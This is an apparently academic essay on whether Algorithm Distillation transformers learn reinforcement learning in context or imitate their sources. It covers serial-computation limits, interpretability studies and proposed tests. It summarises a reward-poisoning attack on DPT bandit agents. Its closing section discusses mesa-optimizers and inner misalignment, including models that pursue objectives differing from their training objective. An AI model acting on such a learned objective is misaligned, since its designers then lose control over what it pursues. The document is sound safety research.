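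Byrnes doubts that more variety would be enough. He starts with learners such as AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. It has one procedure for choosing a move and another for permanently changing its weights afterwards. Over millions of updates, later skills build on earlier ones, and the program finds strategies that nobody demonstrated to it.

Suppose a transformer learns to predict the moves of such a learner, and its weights are then frozen. The transformer has to use its activations, the temporary numbers it computes from its input, to reproduce everything the learner did by changing its weights. Byrnes grants that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, because it would consider every possible program and find the learner among them. But training a transformer explores only the functions that a network of that size can compute.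 The result is the closest available approximation, and he sees no reason for it to contain a different learning algorithm with its own network and update rule.

He expects this imitator to imitate the learner's play well at the stages the data covers. If the data ends after a million moves, the learner itself might improve over the next ten million until it plays far better than anything in the data, but he doesn't expect the imitator to do the same. In his view, the only practical way to find out where millions of updates lead is to carry them out.

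Byrnes therefore separates learning what a teacher knows from learning how the teacher learns. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak point can then defeat the same monster in minutes, without having become any better at finding weak points. So Byrnes gives no weight to the fact that AD models learn faster than their sources. The comparison is inexact in Dark Room, where the goal is new and the model has to find it, but the strategy of searching for the goal and then returning to it appeared throughout the training data.

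He does accept that a transformer can imitate a small number of weight updates. The disagreement is over how far this goes.

### The limit on serial computation

Each layer of a transformer processes all positions in the context in parallel and can use only what earlier layers have computed. A longer context gives the network more material to work on at once, but it does not add sequential steps. If each update in a learning process starts from the result of the one before, a network with $D$ layers can carry out only about $D$ updates in a single pass, and the AD models of 2022 had four layers.

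This limit comes from the architecture, so a transformer trained to maximise reward would have it too. A recurrent network, which passes an updated internal state from each step to the next, would not. Some critics of Byrnes therefore accept much of his conclusion but blame the standard transformer rather than imitation. He replies that a recurrent network with a large enough state could in principle copy another learner's weights and updates, but that training would be unlikely to find this solution and running it would be extremely inefficient.

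A shortage of serial steps was probably not what held AD back on Key-to-Door, judging by two of the smaller experiments by Laskin and colleagues. They varied the size of the transformer and saw some in-context learning at every size. Adding layers improved the results, as one would expect if serial steps were scarce, but so did widening the layers, which adds no serial steps. They also trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same histories. It learned in context too, but consistently did worse than the transformer.

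Ma and colleagues combine the two designs. When their model's record of recent steps is full, one transformer compresses it and the previous summary into a new summary made of a fixed number of learned vectors. A second transformer chooses actions from this summary and the most recent steps. Because each summary builds on the one before, the number of serial computation steps can keep growing during a run. The imitation loss trains the whole system, though they propagate errors back through only a limited number of compressions to reduce computation. They report that a main limitation is that this training is unstable, which gives some support to Byrnes's point that such solutions can exist without being easy to learn.

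### Notes and stored activations

The main reply to Byrnes is that a language model can spread its learning over many passes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next pass. The model can therefore write down a conclusion that took all its layers to reach, and the first layer can use it in later passes. After $T$ tokens, a network with $D$ layers could have carried out up to about $D \times T$ steps in series. For example, the model could write a note about a mistake and use it when a similar problem comes up.

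A second resource is stored activations, the intermediate results that a transformer keeps for every earlier position in the context and can use at later positions. Like the weights, they help determine the next prediction. A model could use them to build up rich representations of a new concept and retrieve those representations when relevant, much as it retrieves knowledge from its weights.

Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, is given several textbooks on the subject in its context. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. A student builds up these layers of understanding over weeks, as her brain changes. The model starts each pass with the same weights and has only the depth of the network to make sense of the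 page. He argues that if this isn't enough for the model to understand the textbooks, it isn't enough for it to understand its own notes either, since the notes are just more text that it has to process in the same way.

Stored activations do not remove this difficulty, because information cannot move from a later layer to an earlier one. What layer 7 computes at one position is unavailable to layer 4 at the next, which can use only the results of the layers before it. Results from later layers can reach it only through the choice of a token, which discards most of what the network computed.

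Critics respond that some notes can take much less work to read than others. A model might learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, try several versions, and look for another when one fails. They concede that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach this and that models were still bad at it. But they think it is too early to rule out, since people also took a long time to develop linear algebra. Others expect that occasional further training on a model's own outputs would be enough. Byrnes would count that as a different system because its weights would no longer be frozen.

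Byrnes predicted the outcome of the linear-algebra experiment, which nobody had run when he proposed it. He also cited what language models could not yet do in mathematics and programming. Such observations soon go out of date, and they are weak evidence about AD because language models learn from human writing and further training, not from the complete histories of a learner.

### How much an AD model has to remember

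An AD model is much less able than a language model to keep notes in its context. The only tokens it chooses are its actions, and these drop out of the context after a few episodes. Whatever the model learns over hundreds of episodes has to be recoverable from the last few.

That is enough for the published tasks because they require remembering so little. Identifying one goal among 81 takes about 6.3 bits, and identifying one pair of cells in Key-to-Door takes about 12.7. The A3C source stored the same facts in a network with more than 16,000 weights, which it adjusted gradually over a long training run. The transformer doesn't need to imitate those weights if it can get the same behaviour from a reward and its location.

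The UCB algorithm is an even easier case, because a transformer can compute each arm's number of pulls and average payout from the record in parallel. A frozen transformer could therefore reproduce UCB's learning exactly, at least up to some number of pulls, without a long chain of updates. The recurrent model of Ma and colleagues kept matching UCB through longer interruptions than it had trained on, so it had learned to preserve these statistics fairly robustly.

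Byrnes's argument therefore applies most strongly to learners whose knowledge cannot be summarised so briefly. A program that has played a million games of chess has learned much that cannot be recovered from its last four games. An AD model trained on such a program's history, with a short context, could at best recognise the stage of play and rely on what its weights already contain about that stage.

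A related objection is that noisy environments require a longer record than the agent keeps. In Dark Room, one success shows the agent all it needs to know. If actions sometimes failed or rewards arrived only some of the time, the agent would have to average over many attempts to tell a good action from a lucky one, and a sliding context window keeps discarding earlier attempts. Longer contexts and compressed memories ease this problem, but they don't add the layered learning that Byrnes has in mind.

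### What the attention maps reveal

Researchers cannot determine what a given network has learned from arguments about what a transformer could learn, and they cannot always determine it from behaviour alone. They can also examine the network's internal activity. Laskin and colleagues took a first step by showing attention maps for five models trained from different random seeds, at two points: when the context had just filled and after 1,900 steps, or 38 episodes.

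The maps show that the networks trained by AD drew on several past episodes to choose the next action. This is evidence about the computation they learned, and it rules out a model that looks only at the current episode. But the maps don't show how the networks use the earlier episodes, and all three views predict attention to them. An imitator needs them to estimate the source's stage, a reward-seeker to find out which actions were rewarded, and a model with Marks's rule to find the last success.

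### Temporal-difference learning inside a transformer

Researchers have studied networks trained in other ways in more detail. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) studies policy evaluation, in which a model estimates how much reward will follow from a given state under a fixed policy. The model in the paper outputs this estimate and never chooses an action.

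Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a standard way to make such estimates. It compares the current estimate for a state with the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state, then reduces the difference. If a list of numbers $\phi_j$ describes the state at step $j$ and the estimate is $w^\top\phi_j$, one round of updates over $n$ recorded steps is

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top\phi_{j+1} - w_l^\top\phi_j\big)\,\phi_j$$

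where $R_{j+1}$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $\alpha$ the step size. Ordinarily, a program stores $w$ and updates it. Wang and colleagues found fixed transformer weights that make each layer carry out exactly one such round, so that $l$ counts layers. The experience in the context determines $w$, and the transformer's own weights never change. They proved this for linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier inputs. With 15 layers, the constructed network's estimates became more accurate as its context grew, on average over 300 random tasks.

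The construction illustrates the limit on serial steps. If every state has its own feature and $w$ starts at zero, the first layer gives value only to states immediately before a reward. The second layer extends value to states two steps before a reward, and so on. A four-layer network of this kind could not assign value to states more than four steps from a reward, though some Dark Room goals are eight steps from the start.

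A construction proves only that such a computation can exist. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a transformer from random weights to see whether training would produce it. They generated 4,000 tasks based on Boyan's chain, a small standard test problem, varying the starting state, transitions, rewards and features. The network had three layers that shared their weights, and none of those weights was fixed in advance. Averaged over 30 training runs and rescaled, the learned weights closely matched the constructed ones. The researchers reached the same conclusion from experiments with the usual form of attention and with CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

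This is good evidence that training can put a reinforcement-learning update inside a frozen network. But the network was not trained by AD, and the outer training loop was itself a TD method that rewarded only accurate value estimates. Wang and colleagues find it less surprising when a network trained to imitate an algorithm implements it. But different computations can produce the same predictions on the training data, so one would have to look inside an AD model to know whether it implements the algorithm it was trained to imitate.

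Their theory also does not explain why training succeeds. For a one-layer network and averaged updates, they prove that weights with a certain structure keep that structure during training. Some weights with this structure implement TD, but they do not prove that training produces the structure. For three other algorithms, they give only constructions and leave open whether training would find them.

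TD learning did not emerge when Wang and colleagues kept the features the same in every task, or when they kept the transitions and the starting distribution the same. Dark Room keeps all of these the same and changes only the position of the reward. The comparison is loose, because the networks were trained differently and for different purposes, but it supports Marks's suspicion that training on such uniform tasks does little to make a network learn a general method.

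### Maps, angles and tagged memories

A network can also learn a method that matches no standard algorithm. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained three-layer transformers by the method behind DPT, so the models learned to predict optimal actions rather than the actions of an agent that is still learning. Each model received a record of exploration in a new environment, followed by the agent's current state. One model learned to navigate a 5 × 5 grid, and another learned to navigate tree-shaped mazes.

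The grid was less uniform than Dark Room. The model received a random ten-number code for each cell instead of coordinates, and the codes were new in every task. It first had to infer from the exploration record which cells were adjacent. It then performed almost optimally after encountering the reward once. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the goal, the model took a shortcut in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices, and often passed through cells missing from the record.

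To find out how, Fang and Rajan trained simple decoders on the network's internal activity and tested them in new environments. The decoders could recover the agent's position and the direction of the goal by the second layer. Performance fell when the researchers blocked that layer's access to memories near the agent or the goal, but memories of the route between the two were unnecessary. They conclude that the model builds a map, calculates the angle from the agent to the goal, and moves in that direction.

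They considered two more familiar explanations, value estimation and route planning. If the model relied on estimated values, as Q-learning does, its activity should contain them. They could decode something similar, but it matched the straight-line distance to the goal more closely than the number of moves to reach it, so it was probably a by-product of the map. If the model planned a route, it should have needed the memories along the way. The map formed in much the same way whether or not the record included a reward.

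In the tree mazes, the model used a different method. At all but six of the test maze's 127 junctions, the best action was to go back towards the root or stay put. In its first layers, the model marked the memories on the path from the root to the reward. To choose an action, it looked for a marked memory of its current position. If it found one, it took the left or right turn indicated there, and otherwise it went back towards the root. The model's decision did not change when the researchers restricted the last layer to memories of the current position, but it did worse when they allowed that layer only unmarked ones.

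These marks are an example of the stored activations in the reply to Byrnes. The model's memories held results it had computed from other memories, and it used them later without recomputing them. But this all happened within three layers, so it is not evidence that a network can keep building on stored results over thousands of steps. It does show that a shallow network can avoid a long chain of updates by finding a shorter computation, such as calculating an angle, which takes the same number of steps whether the goal is two cells away or eight.

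Fang and Rajan's evidence is about the computations their models learned, and the blocking experiments make it stronger than decoding alone would, because a network can contain information it never uses. They analysed the best of five trained models in most detail. An AD model might work differently, because it has to predict a learner's mistakes as well as its successes, and in Dark Room it receives the coordinates that Fang and Rajan's model had to infer.

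The two methods are more sophisticated than the rule Marks described, but each is suited to its own family of tasks. Moving towards the goal works on an open grid but would fail if a wall blocked the way. Going back towards the root is a good default only in a tree with one reward, where nearly every position is off the path to the reward.

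## Tests that would separate the views

Rising performance on a held-out task cannot separate the views because all of them predict it. If a rise had a 95% chance under each view, seeing one would leave their relative odds unchanged. Moving the goal to a new cell doesn't separate them either, because later play in a source's history also earns more reward, so a model that imitates later play and a model that pursues reward would take much the same actions. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* makes a related argument about the whole field, that average return and success on held-out tasks do not establish that an agent can adapt when its task changes.

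A better test alters the record or the task so that reward and the usual course of improvement favour different actions.

### Copying a learner and copying a timetable

On the imitation view, how a model responds to reward should depend on what produced its training histories. A3C changes its behaviour because of the rewards it gets, so a model that copies A3C should also respond to reward, at roughly the same pace. The demonstrators that Zisman and colleagues built for AD^ε followed a fixed noise schedule, and a model that copied this schedule would act less randomly over time even if it never received any reward.

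With a short context, the two kinds of copy are hard to tell apart. The context doesn't show how long the run has lasted, so the model has to estimate the noise from the last few episodes. In the training data, steady play and frequent reward went together. Four episodes without a reward therefore look like an early, noisy stage, and a good predictor would keep wandering, much as a copy of A3C would. The timetable matters on its own only if the model has information about elapsed time, for example from a step counter or a context that covers the entire history. Even then, the timetable determines only how random the play is, and the model still needs rewards to find the goal.

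The table gives the predictions, assuming that the timetable copier has a clock and that the narrow rule is the one Marks proposed for Dark Room. Tests labelled "Proposed" have no known published result on an AD model.

| Change | Pursues reward | Copies a source that responds to reward | Copies a fixed timetable | Follows the narrow rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward is 0 | Keeps searching | Wanders like a beginner | Plays more steadily anyway | Wanders | Proposed |
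| Rewards trade places between episodes | Heads for wrongly credited places | Does the same, more gradually | Steadies on schedule, but may aim at the wrong place | Heads for a wrongly credited place | Proposed |
| Rewards change sign | Avoids the goal | Learns to avoid it gradually | Steadies on schedule | Depends on how the rule treats −1 | Proposed |
| Episodes run from best to worst | Uses the earlier success | Plays worse | Follows the clock, not the order | Uses the earlier success | Proposed |
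| The goal moves mid-run | Searches again | Gives up the old goal slowly, then relearns slowly | Never goes back to wandering | Returns until the last success leaves the context | Proposed |
| The run outlasts the source's training | Improves further if it can | Levels off near the source's final level | Levels off at the final noise level | Levels off once it knows the goal | Partly tested |
| A better action exists that the source never takes | Takes it once the context shows that it pays | Does not take it | Does not take it | Does not take it | Proposed |
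| The source gets worse during training | Improves anyway, on the strongest version | Gets worse | Becomes more random | Learns a different rule, if any | Proposed |

### Removing or rearranging rewards

Setting every reward to 0 separates only the timetable from the other models. Without rewards, a reward-seeker can use only its record of where it has already looked, and the remaining models wander. Setting every reward to 1 is a worse test. In Dark Room, a long run of 1s occurred in training only while the source stood on the goal, so any of the models might stay where it is.

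A sharper version of the test uses a good player's record. Suppose the context contains four episodes in which a trained source walked five steps to a cell and stayed there, but the experimenter has changed every reward from 1 to 0. An imitator that judges skill by movement should still go to that cell, because a skilled source would. A reward-seeker should look elsewhere, because the context shows 64 steps at that cell without a reward. Fang and Rajan found that their model built its map even without rewards, but this does not settle the question because it concerns how the model represents a place, not where it goes.

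Shuffling rewards in Dark Room can create impossible histories. If a wandering episode receives the rewards of a successful one, the agent appears to have earned 16 rewards while passing through many different cells, which cannot happen in a room with one goal. Bandits are more suitable because any sequence of rewards is possible there. Shuffling the rewards makes the arms look alike, and swapping 0s and 1s makes an arm that gives a reward 70% of the time look like one that does so 30% of the time. But a reward-seeker, a copy of UCB and a rule of repeating winning arms would all react in the same direction. Only a model that followed a fixed schedule for settling on an arm, whatever the rewards, would behave differently, and the reversed bandit described earlier already counts against that explanation for AD.

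### When someone tampers with the rewards

The nearest published experiment uses DPT, the transformer trained on optimal actions. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) corrupted the rewards that DPT saw while it was acting in bandits with five arms, whose average payouts lay between 0 and 1. On 40% of pulls, an attacker changed the displayed payout by adding a different amount for each arm. The attacker was trained to choose amounts that would lower DPT's true payouts, with a penalty for large changes.

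They measured regret, or how much less the agent truly earned over 500 pulls than it would have by always choosing the best arm. The attacker in the table was trained against the ordinary DPT and then used against all four methods.

| Method | Regret with true rewards | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 97.7 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 95.8 |
| DPT retrained on corrupted rewards | 13.0 | 24.8 |

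Sasnauskas and colleagues found a similar effect in a 5 × 5 Dark Room with two goals, one giving a reward of 1 per step and the other 2. The attacker could raise or lower a displayed reward by 1. Over 200-step episodes, DPT's true return fell from 306.8 to 143.5.

DPT clearly relied on the displayed rewards, but it would do so whether it pursued reward or used the rewards as evidence of which action an expert would take. A retrained model with the same network and kind of prediction loss is more revealing. Its training contexts contained corrupted rewards, but its target actions were still the correct best ones. It learned not to choose an arm just because the arm's displayed payout was high. How such a model uses rewards in its context therefore depends on how rewards were paired with target actions in training.

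Running the same attack on an AD model trained on UCB would give a clearer test of imitation. UCB doesn't check whether rewards are plausible, so a faithful copy should have about the same regret as UCB did, near 96. A model that pursued true rewards and had learned their usual range could discount implausible ones and achieve lower regret. At each pull, the experimenter can also compute UCB's next choice from the corrupted record and compare it with the model's probabilities.

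### Putting the episodes in the wrong order

Laskin and colleagues filled AD's context with play from different stages of the source's learning, but did not reorder a given set of episodes to make the source appear to get worse.

In an earlier example, the context held four episodes with success rates of 40, 42, 44 and 46%, and the source's next episode had a rate of 48%. Reversing the four episodes leaves their average at 43%. An imitator that had learned to play five points above the average would still play at 48%, while one that had learned to continue the trend would drop to 38%. The imitation view alone does not determine which rule the model learned, because both work equally well on histories of steady improvement.

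A real test would need larger differences, since four wins and losses are too few to detect a two-point change. The experimenter could put an expert episode first and three nearly random ones after it, then compare the result with the opposite order. If the random episodes contain no rewards, both orders reveal the same goal, and a reward-seeker and a model following Marks's rule should both go to it either way. Worse play after the declining order would support imitation, though the model might also attend less to older steps. To check this, the experimenter could keep the first episode the same and replace the three random episodes with expert walks to the goal.

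### A goal that moves

Moving the goal is the most informative of these tests because the views make different predictions about how long the agent keeps visiting the old goal and what it does after finding the new one.

One possible test starts with an AD model trained in Dark Room on histories whose goals never moved. Its context holds 80 steps, or four episodes. The goal is three cells up and two to the right of the centre, and by episode 50 the agent reaches it in five steps and earns 16 rewards per episode. Before episode 51, the experimenter moves the goal to the cell three down and two to the left of the centre, without signalling the change to the agent.

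| Episode | Pursues reward | Copies A3C | Copies a timetable | Follows the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | Walks to the old goal, then searches for 15 steps | Walks to the old goal and mostly stays | Walks to the old goal and stays | Walks to the old goal and stays |
| 52 | Searches cells it has not checked | Usually returns to the old goal | Returns | Returns |
| 53 | Keeps searching, or goes to the new goal if it has found it | Usually returns | Returns | Returns |
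| 54 | The same | Returns a little less often | Returns | Returns for the last time |
| 55 onwards | The same | Slowly gives up the old goal and wanders more | Walks straight to some cell, perhaps still the old one | Wanders, with about a 7% chance of success per episode |
| After finding the new goal | Earns 16 per episode | Returns occasionally, then more often | Earns 16 per episode | Earns 16 per episode |

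The reward-seeker in this table allows that a goal can move. By the time it reaches the old goal and finds nothing, it has seen six cells since the move, counting the centre. It can check up to 15 more before episode 51 ends and at most 20 new ones in each later episode, so it cannot rule out the whole room before the end of episode 54. In practice it would need longer, because its routes from the centre would overlap.

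The narrow rule predicts more exactly when the agent will stop returning to the old goal. The agent last succeeds there in episode 50, and the final reward from that episode leaves the context at the end of episode 54. The agent then moves at random and takes about 14 episodes on average to find the new goal, so its first success there should come near episode 68. If the experimenter doubled the context to eight episodes, the agent would keep returning to the old goal until episode 58. The longer context would not have this effect on a reward-seeker that had recognised that the goal had moved.

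A copy of A3C has no such deadline and might keep returning to the old goal well after episode 55. Its own walks there stay in the context after the rewards have gone, and they look like the behaviour of a source with a settled policy, which A3C would weaken only a little with each unrewarded episode. Experimenters can find out how long A3C itself persists by moving the goal during its training. After the copy discovers the new goal, it should improve gradually, as the source did the first time, whereas the reward-seeker and the narrow rule both go straight back to it in the next episode.

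The timetable copier is late in its schedule, when the demonstrator acted with almost no noise, so it should not return to random play. Once the old rewards have left its context, its recent movements suggest that the goal is in the old place, but the missing rewards suggest that it is elsewhere. No training history contained that conflict, so the imitation view does not predict which cell it would choose.

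A cruder reward-seeker could behave like the narrow rule for several episodes. Suppose it judges the old goal by the average reward there over the last four episodes and stays at the cell for 16 steps each time. The average falls from 1 to 0.75 after episode 51, then to 0.5, 0.25 and 0. It keeps returning through episode 54 because the old goal still has the highest average of any cell. A quick search elsewhere would therefore support the reward view, but repeated visits to the old goal would not refute it. Training on fixed goals also did nothing to prepare the model for a move.

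Return drops to 0 and later recovers in nearly every case, so it would hide most of these differences on its own. The experimenter should also record which cells the agent visits. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* similarly recommends reporting how well agents recover after a change and how much outdated context affects them. Models for this test should not train on moving goals, because a good imitator would then also learn to search after an unexpected failure, as its sources did.

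### Runs that outlast the source

Some test runs have lasted longer than the training histories. In Key-to-Door, Zisman and colleagues trained a student on the 200-episode noise schedule and ran it for 1,000 episodes. They describe the student as fairly stable at every pace they tried. Nothing in a four-episode context indicates that episode 200 has passed, so none of the views predicts a collapse at that point.

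Training on histories that end while the source is still improving would help separate the views. Tarasov and colleagues came close to this design when they trained AD models on the first third of each history. The models' low scores fit the view that they copy the source's improvement and level off near the end of their data. But the test runs lasted only 100 episodes, so slow learning could also explain some of the shortfall.

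Improvement beyond the point where A3C stopped would not settle the matter either, because a model that had learned A3C's way of learning, and not just its behaviour at each stage, would also keep improving. The experimenter could train A3C for longer and check whether the model had followed A3C's later learning curve. If the model improved much faster, or reached a level that A3C never did, imitation would be a less likely explanation.

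### Actions the source never took

Suppose Dark Room had a sixth action that carried the agent straight to the goal, and no source ever used it. The experimenter could add an episode to the context in which an agent takes this action and receives a reward. A reward-seeker should then try the action, while an imitator should give it almost no probability.

If the model never took the action, this would be weak evidence for imitation. Training would have pushed the action's probability towards zero in every context, so the network might be unable to choose it regardless of what it had inferred about rewards. A fairer test uses an action that the source takes elsewhere but avoids in one kind of situation. For example, the demonstrators could always detour around the same cell, even though walking through it was quicker and safe. If the context showed the shorter route earning more reward and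 the model then used such routes to new goals, it would have corrected an error that all the demonstrators consistently made, which averaging their behaviour cannot do.

The training method can also produce unfamiliar actions by accident. For the harder Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues used label smoothing, which spreads part of the probability in each training target evenly over all actions. At their setting of 0.2, with five actions, the target gives the source's action a probability of 0.84 and each of the others 0.04. A model trained this way should sometimes choose an action that the source would never have taken, regardless of reward.

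### Sources that get worse

Zisman and colleagues' method makes it easy to build a source whose performance declines. The experimenter would start the demonstrator without noise and raise the noise to 1, or reverse the order of the episodes in existing histories. If a model trained on these histories still improved steadily with practice, that would be strong evidence against the view that it copies the course of its source's learning.

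With the published noise schedule, though, reversing the histories would make almost no difference, because the noise barely changes within one context. On the 2,000-episode schedule in Key-to-Door, the probability of the best step learned from the original histories would differ from that learned from the reversed ones by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Both models might improve at test time, because a reward would still show where the goal is, and the demonstrator would still usually head there when its noise was low. To make the direction matter, the experimenter would have to keep only widely spaced episodes, so that play clearly got worse within each context.

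Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, studied sources that did not learn at all. They replaced 30% of the PPO agents that produced their histories with agents that acted at random. They then compared AD trained on all the histories with AD trained on a filtered set, which favoured histories with a high score $U = I + \lambda S$, where

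$$I = \frac{\bar R + (R_{\text{highest}} - R_{\text{lowest}})}{2R_{\max}}, \qquad S = 1 - \frac{\text{average drop between episodes}}{R_{\max}}$$

Here $\bar R$ is the history's average return, $R_{\max}$ is the highest return available in that environment, and $\lambda$ was 1 in the main experiments. In Dark Room, filtering raised AD's average test return by 25.1% when all the sources were PPO agents and by 90.7% when 30% of them were random. Across four grid tasks, the corresponding average gains were 8.8% and 27.8%, but filtering made almost no difference in Key-to-Door.

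The random histories should hurt an imitator's performance, because they change what usually follows aimless play. Each Dark Room history had 1,000 steps, or 50 episodes of the usual length. If a PPO agent plays aimlessly for its first 10 episodes, and a random agent for all 50, about two-thirds of the aimless excerpts come from random agents. The best prediction after such an excerpt is then usually more aimless play. The filter only repeated the better existing histories, so its success slightly favours this explanation over a shortage of information about rewards. But random histories also use up training time, which would slow a model learning to pursue reward.

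The experiment does not show what happens when a source gets worse, and the filter would barely distinguish such a source from one that improves. If a history rises evenly from 0 to the maximum over 50 episodes, $I$ is 0.75 and $S$ is 1. If it falls evenly instead, $I$ is the same, because the average and the range do not depend on order, and $S$ is still 0.98.

### Failures with more than one explanation

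Many of these changes produce contexts unlike anything in training, such as a reward of −1 for a model that has only seen 0 and 1. If the model then plays badly, it may lack the goal the experimenter was testing for, or it may be unable to process the input.

Such failures are hard to interpret. In the interrupted bandit task of Ma and colleagues, their long-context AD model did worse when the interruption was longer than in training. It may have treated the extra unrewarded steps as real failures of the arms, an error that either a crude reward-seeker or a poor copy of UCB could make. But its training sequences were only 150 steps long and the longest test sequences had 300, so it may also have had trouble with positions it was never trained on.

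Some changes stay closer to the training data. In the harder Dark Room, where the agent gets at most one reward per episode, Laskin and colleagues randomly hid half of the model's input during training. If they hid each item independently, about one in 16 contexts with four successes had all four rewards hidden. An experimenter could therefore hide all four rewards and about half of the other input, and the context would still resemble some the model trained on. If the agent no longer returned to the goal, its earlier visits must have depended on the rewards. If it still returned, its record of movements was enough to guide it, though a reward-seeker could also infer the reward's likely location from a skilled player's route.

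## What the answer means for arguments about learned objectives

Before AD was introduced, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training a network on one objective could produce a network that pursues another. This argument led safety researchers to take an interest in AD. AD looks like a possible example because its loss measures only prediction, while its models behave as if they were pursuing reward.

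### Optimizers inside a trained model

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through options, such as actions or plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A training algorithm fits this definition because it searches through possible weights. It is the base optimizer, and the quantity it improves is the base objective. If the trained network also searches in this way, it is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it uses is its mesa-objective.

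On this definition, something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a good shape. Hubinger and colleagues therefore separate the mesa-objective from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from a system's actions. Any system, even a brick, has a behavioural objective, but only an optimizer has a mesa-objective. A rising return in Dark Room is evidence only about the behavioural objective.

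On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger explained why the definition refers to internal structure. Suppose a model learns to solve small mazes that always have a green arrow at the exit. In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, it might head for the exit or for the arrow, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in training. That depends on the inductive biases of training, meaning its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Hubinger argued that studying those biases requires describing the internal structure of the competing solutions.

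Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match the designers' intentions, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective, which the mesa-optimizer pursues, match the base objective. In AD, the base objective is the imitation loss, but the experimenters presumably want a model that learns new tasks well. Inner misalignment is therefore not always harmful. An AD model that pursued reward would be misaligned with its base objective, because it would not reproduce the source's mistakes, but the experimenters would probably be pleased with it.

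Hubinger and colleagues also discuss when training is likely to produce an optimizer, and several of their conditions bear on AD. One is variety. In their toy model there are $N$ kinds of task, each requiring a completely different policy, and training has a total budget $P$ of optimization effort. Producing a network that can do $x$ units of search for itself costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the remainder over all the tasks, so each task receives

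$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x$$

If $f(x) = x^2$ and the budget is large enough, the best value of $x$ is $N/2$, or 1 unit of search for two tasks and 10 for twenty. The 81 tasks of Dark Room add little pressure toward search, because the same policy, walking to a given cell, works for all of them.

Another condition is memory that lasts from one episode to the next, which Hubinger and colleagues thought would make it easier for a network to run an optimization process. They called such an architecture hypothetical, although RL² already adapted across episodes, and an AD context that spans several episodes also carries information between them. They also suggested that predicting people might require running something like human judgement, including human motives. Similarly, AD might need to run a reinforcement learner in order to predict one.

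### Search and control

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimization" to mean two different things. In selection, a process tries many candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs the best, so only the final choice counts. In control, the process gets only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile has one flight, and each course correction changes what it can do next.

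Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but excludes control, and Demski did not think this exclusion was obviously right. A thermostat, for example, controls a room's temperature without comparing any options. A plant does something far more complicated without representing a target internally. A guided missile may model its target's position but still steer by a fixed formula. A chess program is also a controller, because every move in a game counts, but it chooses each move by selection.

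An agent run by an AD model is a controller in this sense. It cannot undo a step, and Demski uses bandits as an example of control because every pull has a real payout. It is uncertain whether the network does any selection before it acts. If it has learned only Marks's shortcut of returning to a rewarded place, it resembles a thermostat. If it computes UCB's score for each of ten arms and favours the highest, it technically meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it compares options on a score that it represents.

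That second network would still be a poor example of the optimizers they fear, which take extreme actions nobody intended. It applies a fixed formula to ten arms, so it has no such actions available. For safety, how large a space a network can search and how far ahead it can look matter more than whether it counts as an optimizer.

Designers can also build search into a system. Son and colleagues gave a distilled transformer a planning procedure that simulates the outcomes of possible actions, so that it could depart from the poor behaviour it had learned from its source. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network with built-in search may be less likely to develop its own, because it would gain less from doing so.

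### The argument over Algorithm Distillation

Laskin and colleagues claimed that AD learns a more data-efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm than the one that generated its data. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what this meant. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie called the model a proof of concept of a powerful implicit mesa-optimizer, and took it as evidence that current architectures could easily become inner misaligned. Adam Jermyn agreed that an inner optimizer seemed to be present.

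The learning curves alone don't establish Segerie's conclusion. Showing that the model is a mesa-optimizer would require finding search inside the network, and showing inner misalignment would also require finding an objective that differs from the imitation loss. The published results contain no clear case of such an objective. When Laskin and colleagues moved the rewards to the even-numbered arms, the model did nearly as well as UCB, as a model aligned with its base objective should.

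Another commenter accepted that the paper showed something about agents inside generative models, but thought it showed less than Segerie claimed. Models trained to imitate agents can learn to behave like agents, but it does not follow that a model trained purely to predict will develop an agent when nothing in its data requires one.

The distinction is sound, though later experiments make it less clear. Zisman and Poddar and their colleagues trained students that learned to search for goals, although the teachers already knew where the goals were. Searching was the best prediction available to a student without that knowledge, so minimizing the loss required searching even though no teacher had demonstrated it.

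Logan Riggs noted that the usual worry about inner misalignment involves a model that forgoes reward in early episodes to gain more in later ones, and he saw no evidence of that here. A copy of UCB does give up a little expected reward, though. In the earlier example, UCB chooses an arm that has given a reward in 1 of 3 pulls over one that has given a reward in 18 of 30. If all reward rates were equally likely beforehand, the expected rewards are 0.40 and 0.59, so UCB gives up about 0.19 on that pull to learn more. An AD model that did the same would be copying UCB's bonus for uncertainty and need not be aiming for reward on later pulls.

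A test across episodes would reveal more. Suppose that pressing a switch halved the agent's reward in the current episode and doubled its reward in every later one. A3C credits an action only with reward from the same episode, so it would learn not to press the switch, and so would a faithful copy. A model that pressed the switch after its context had shown the effect would be pursuing something that its source did not. No published AD experiment includes such a choice.

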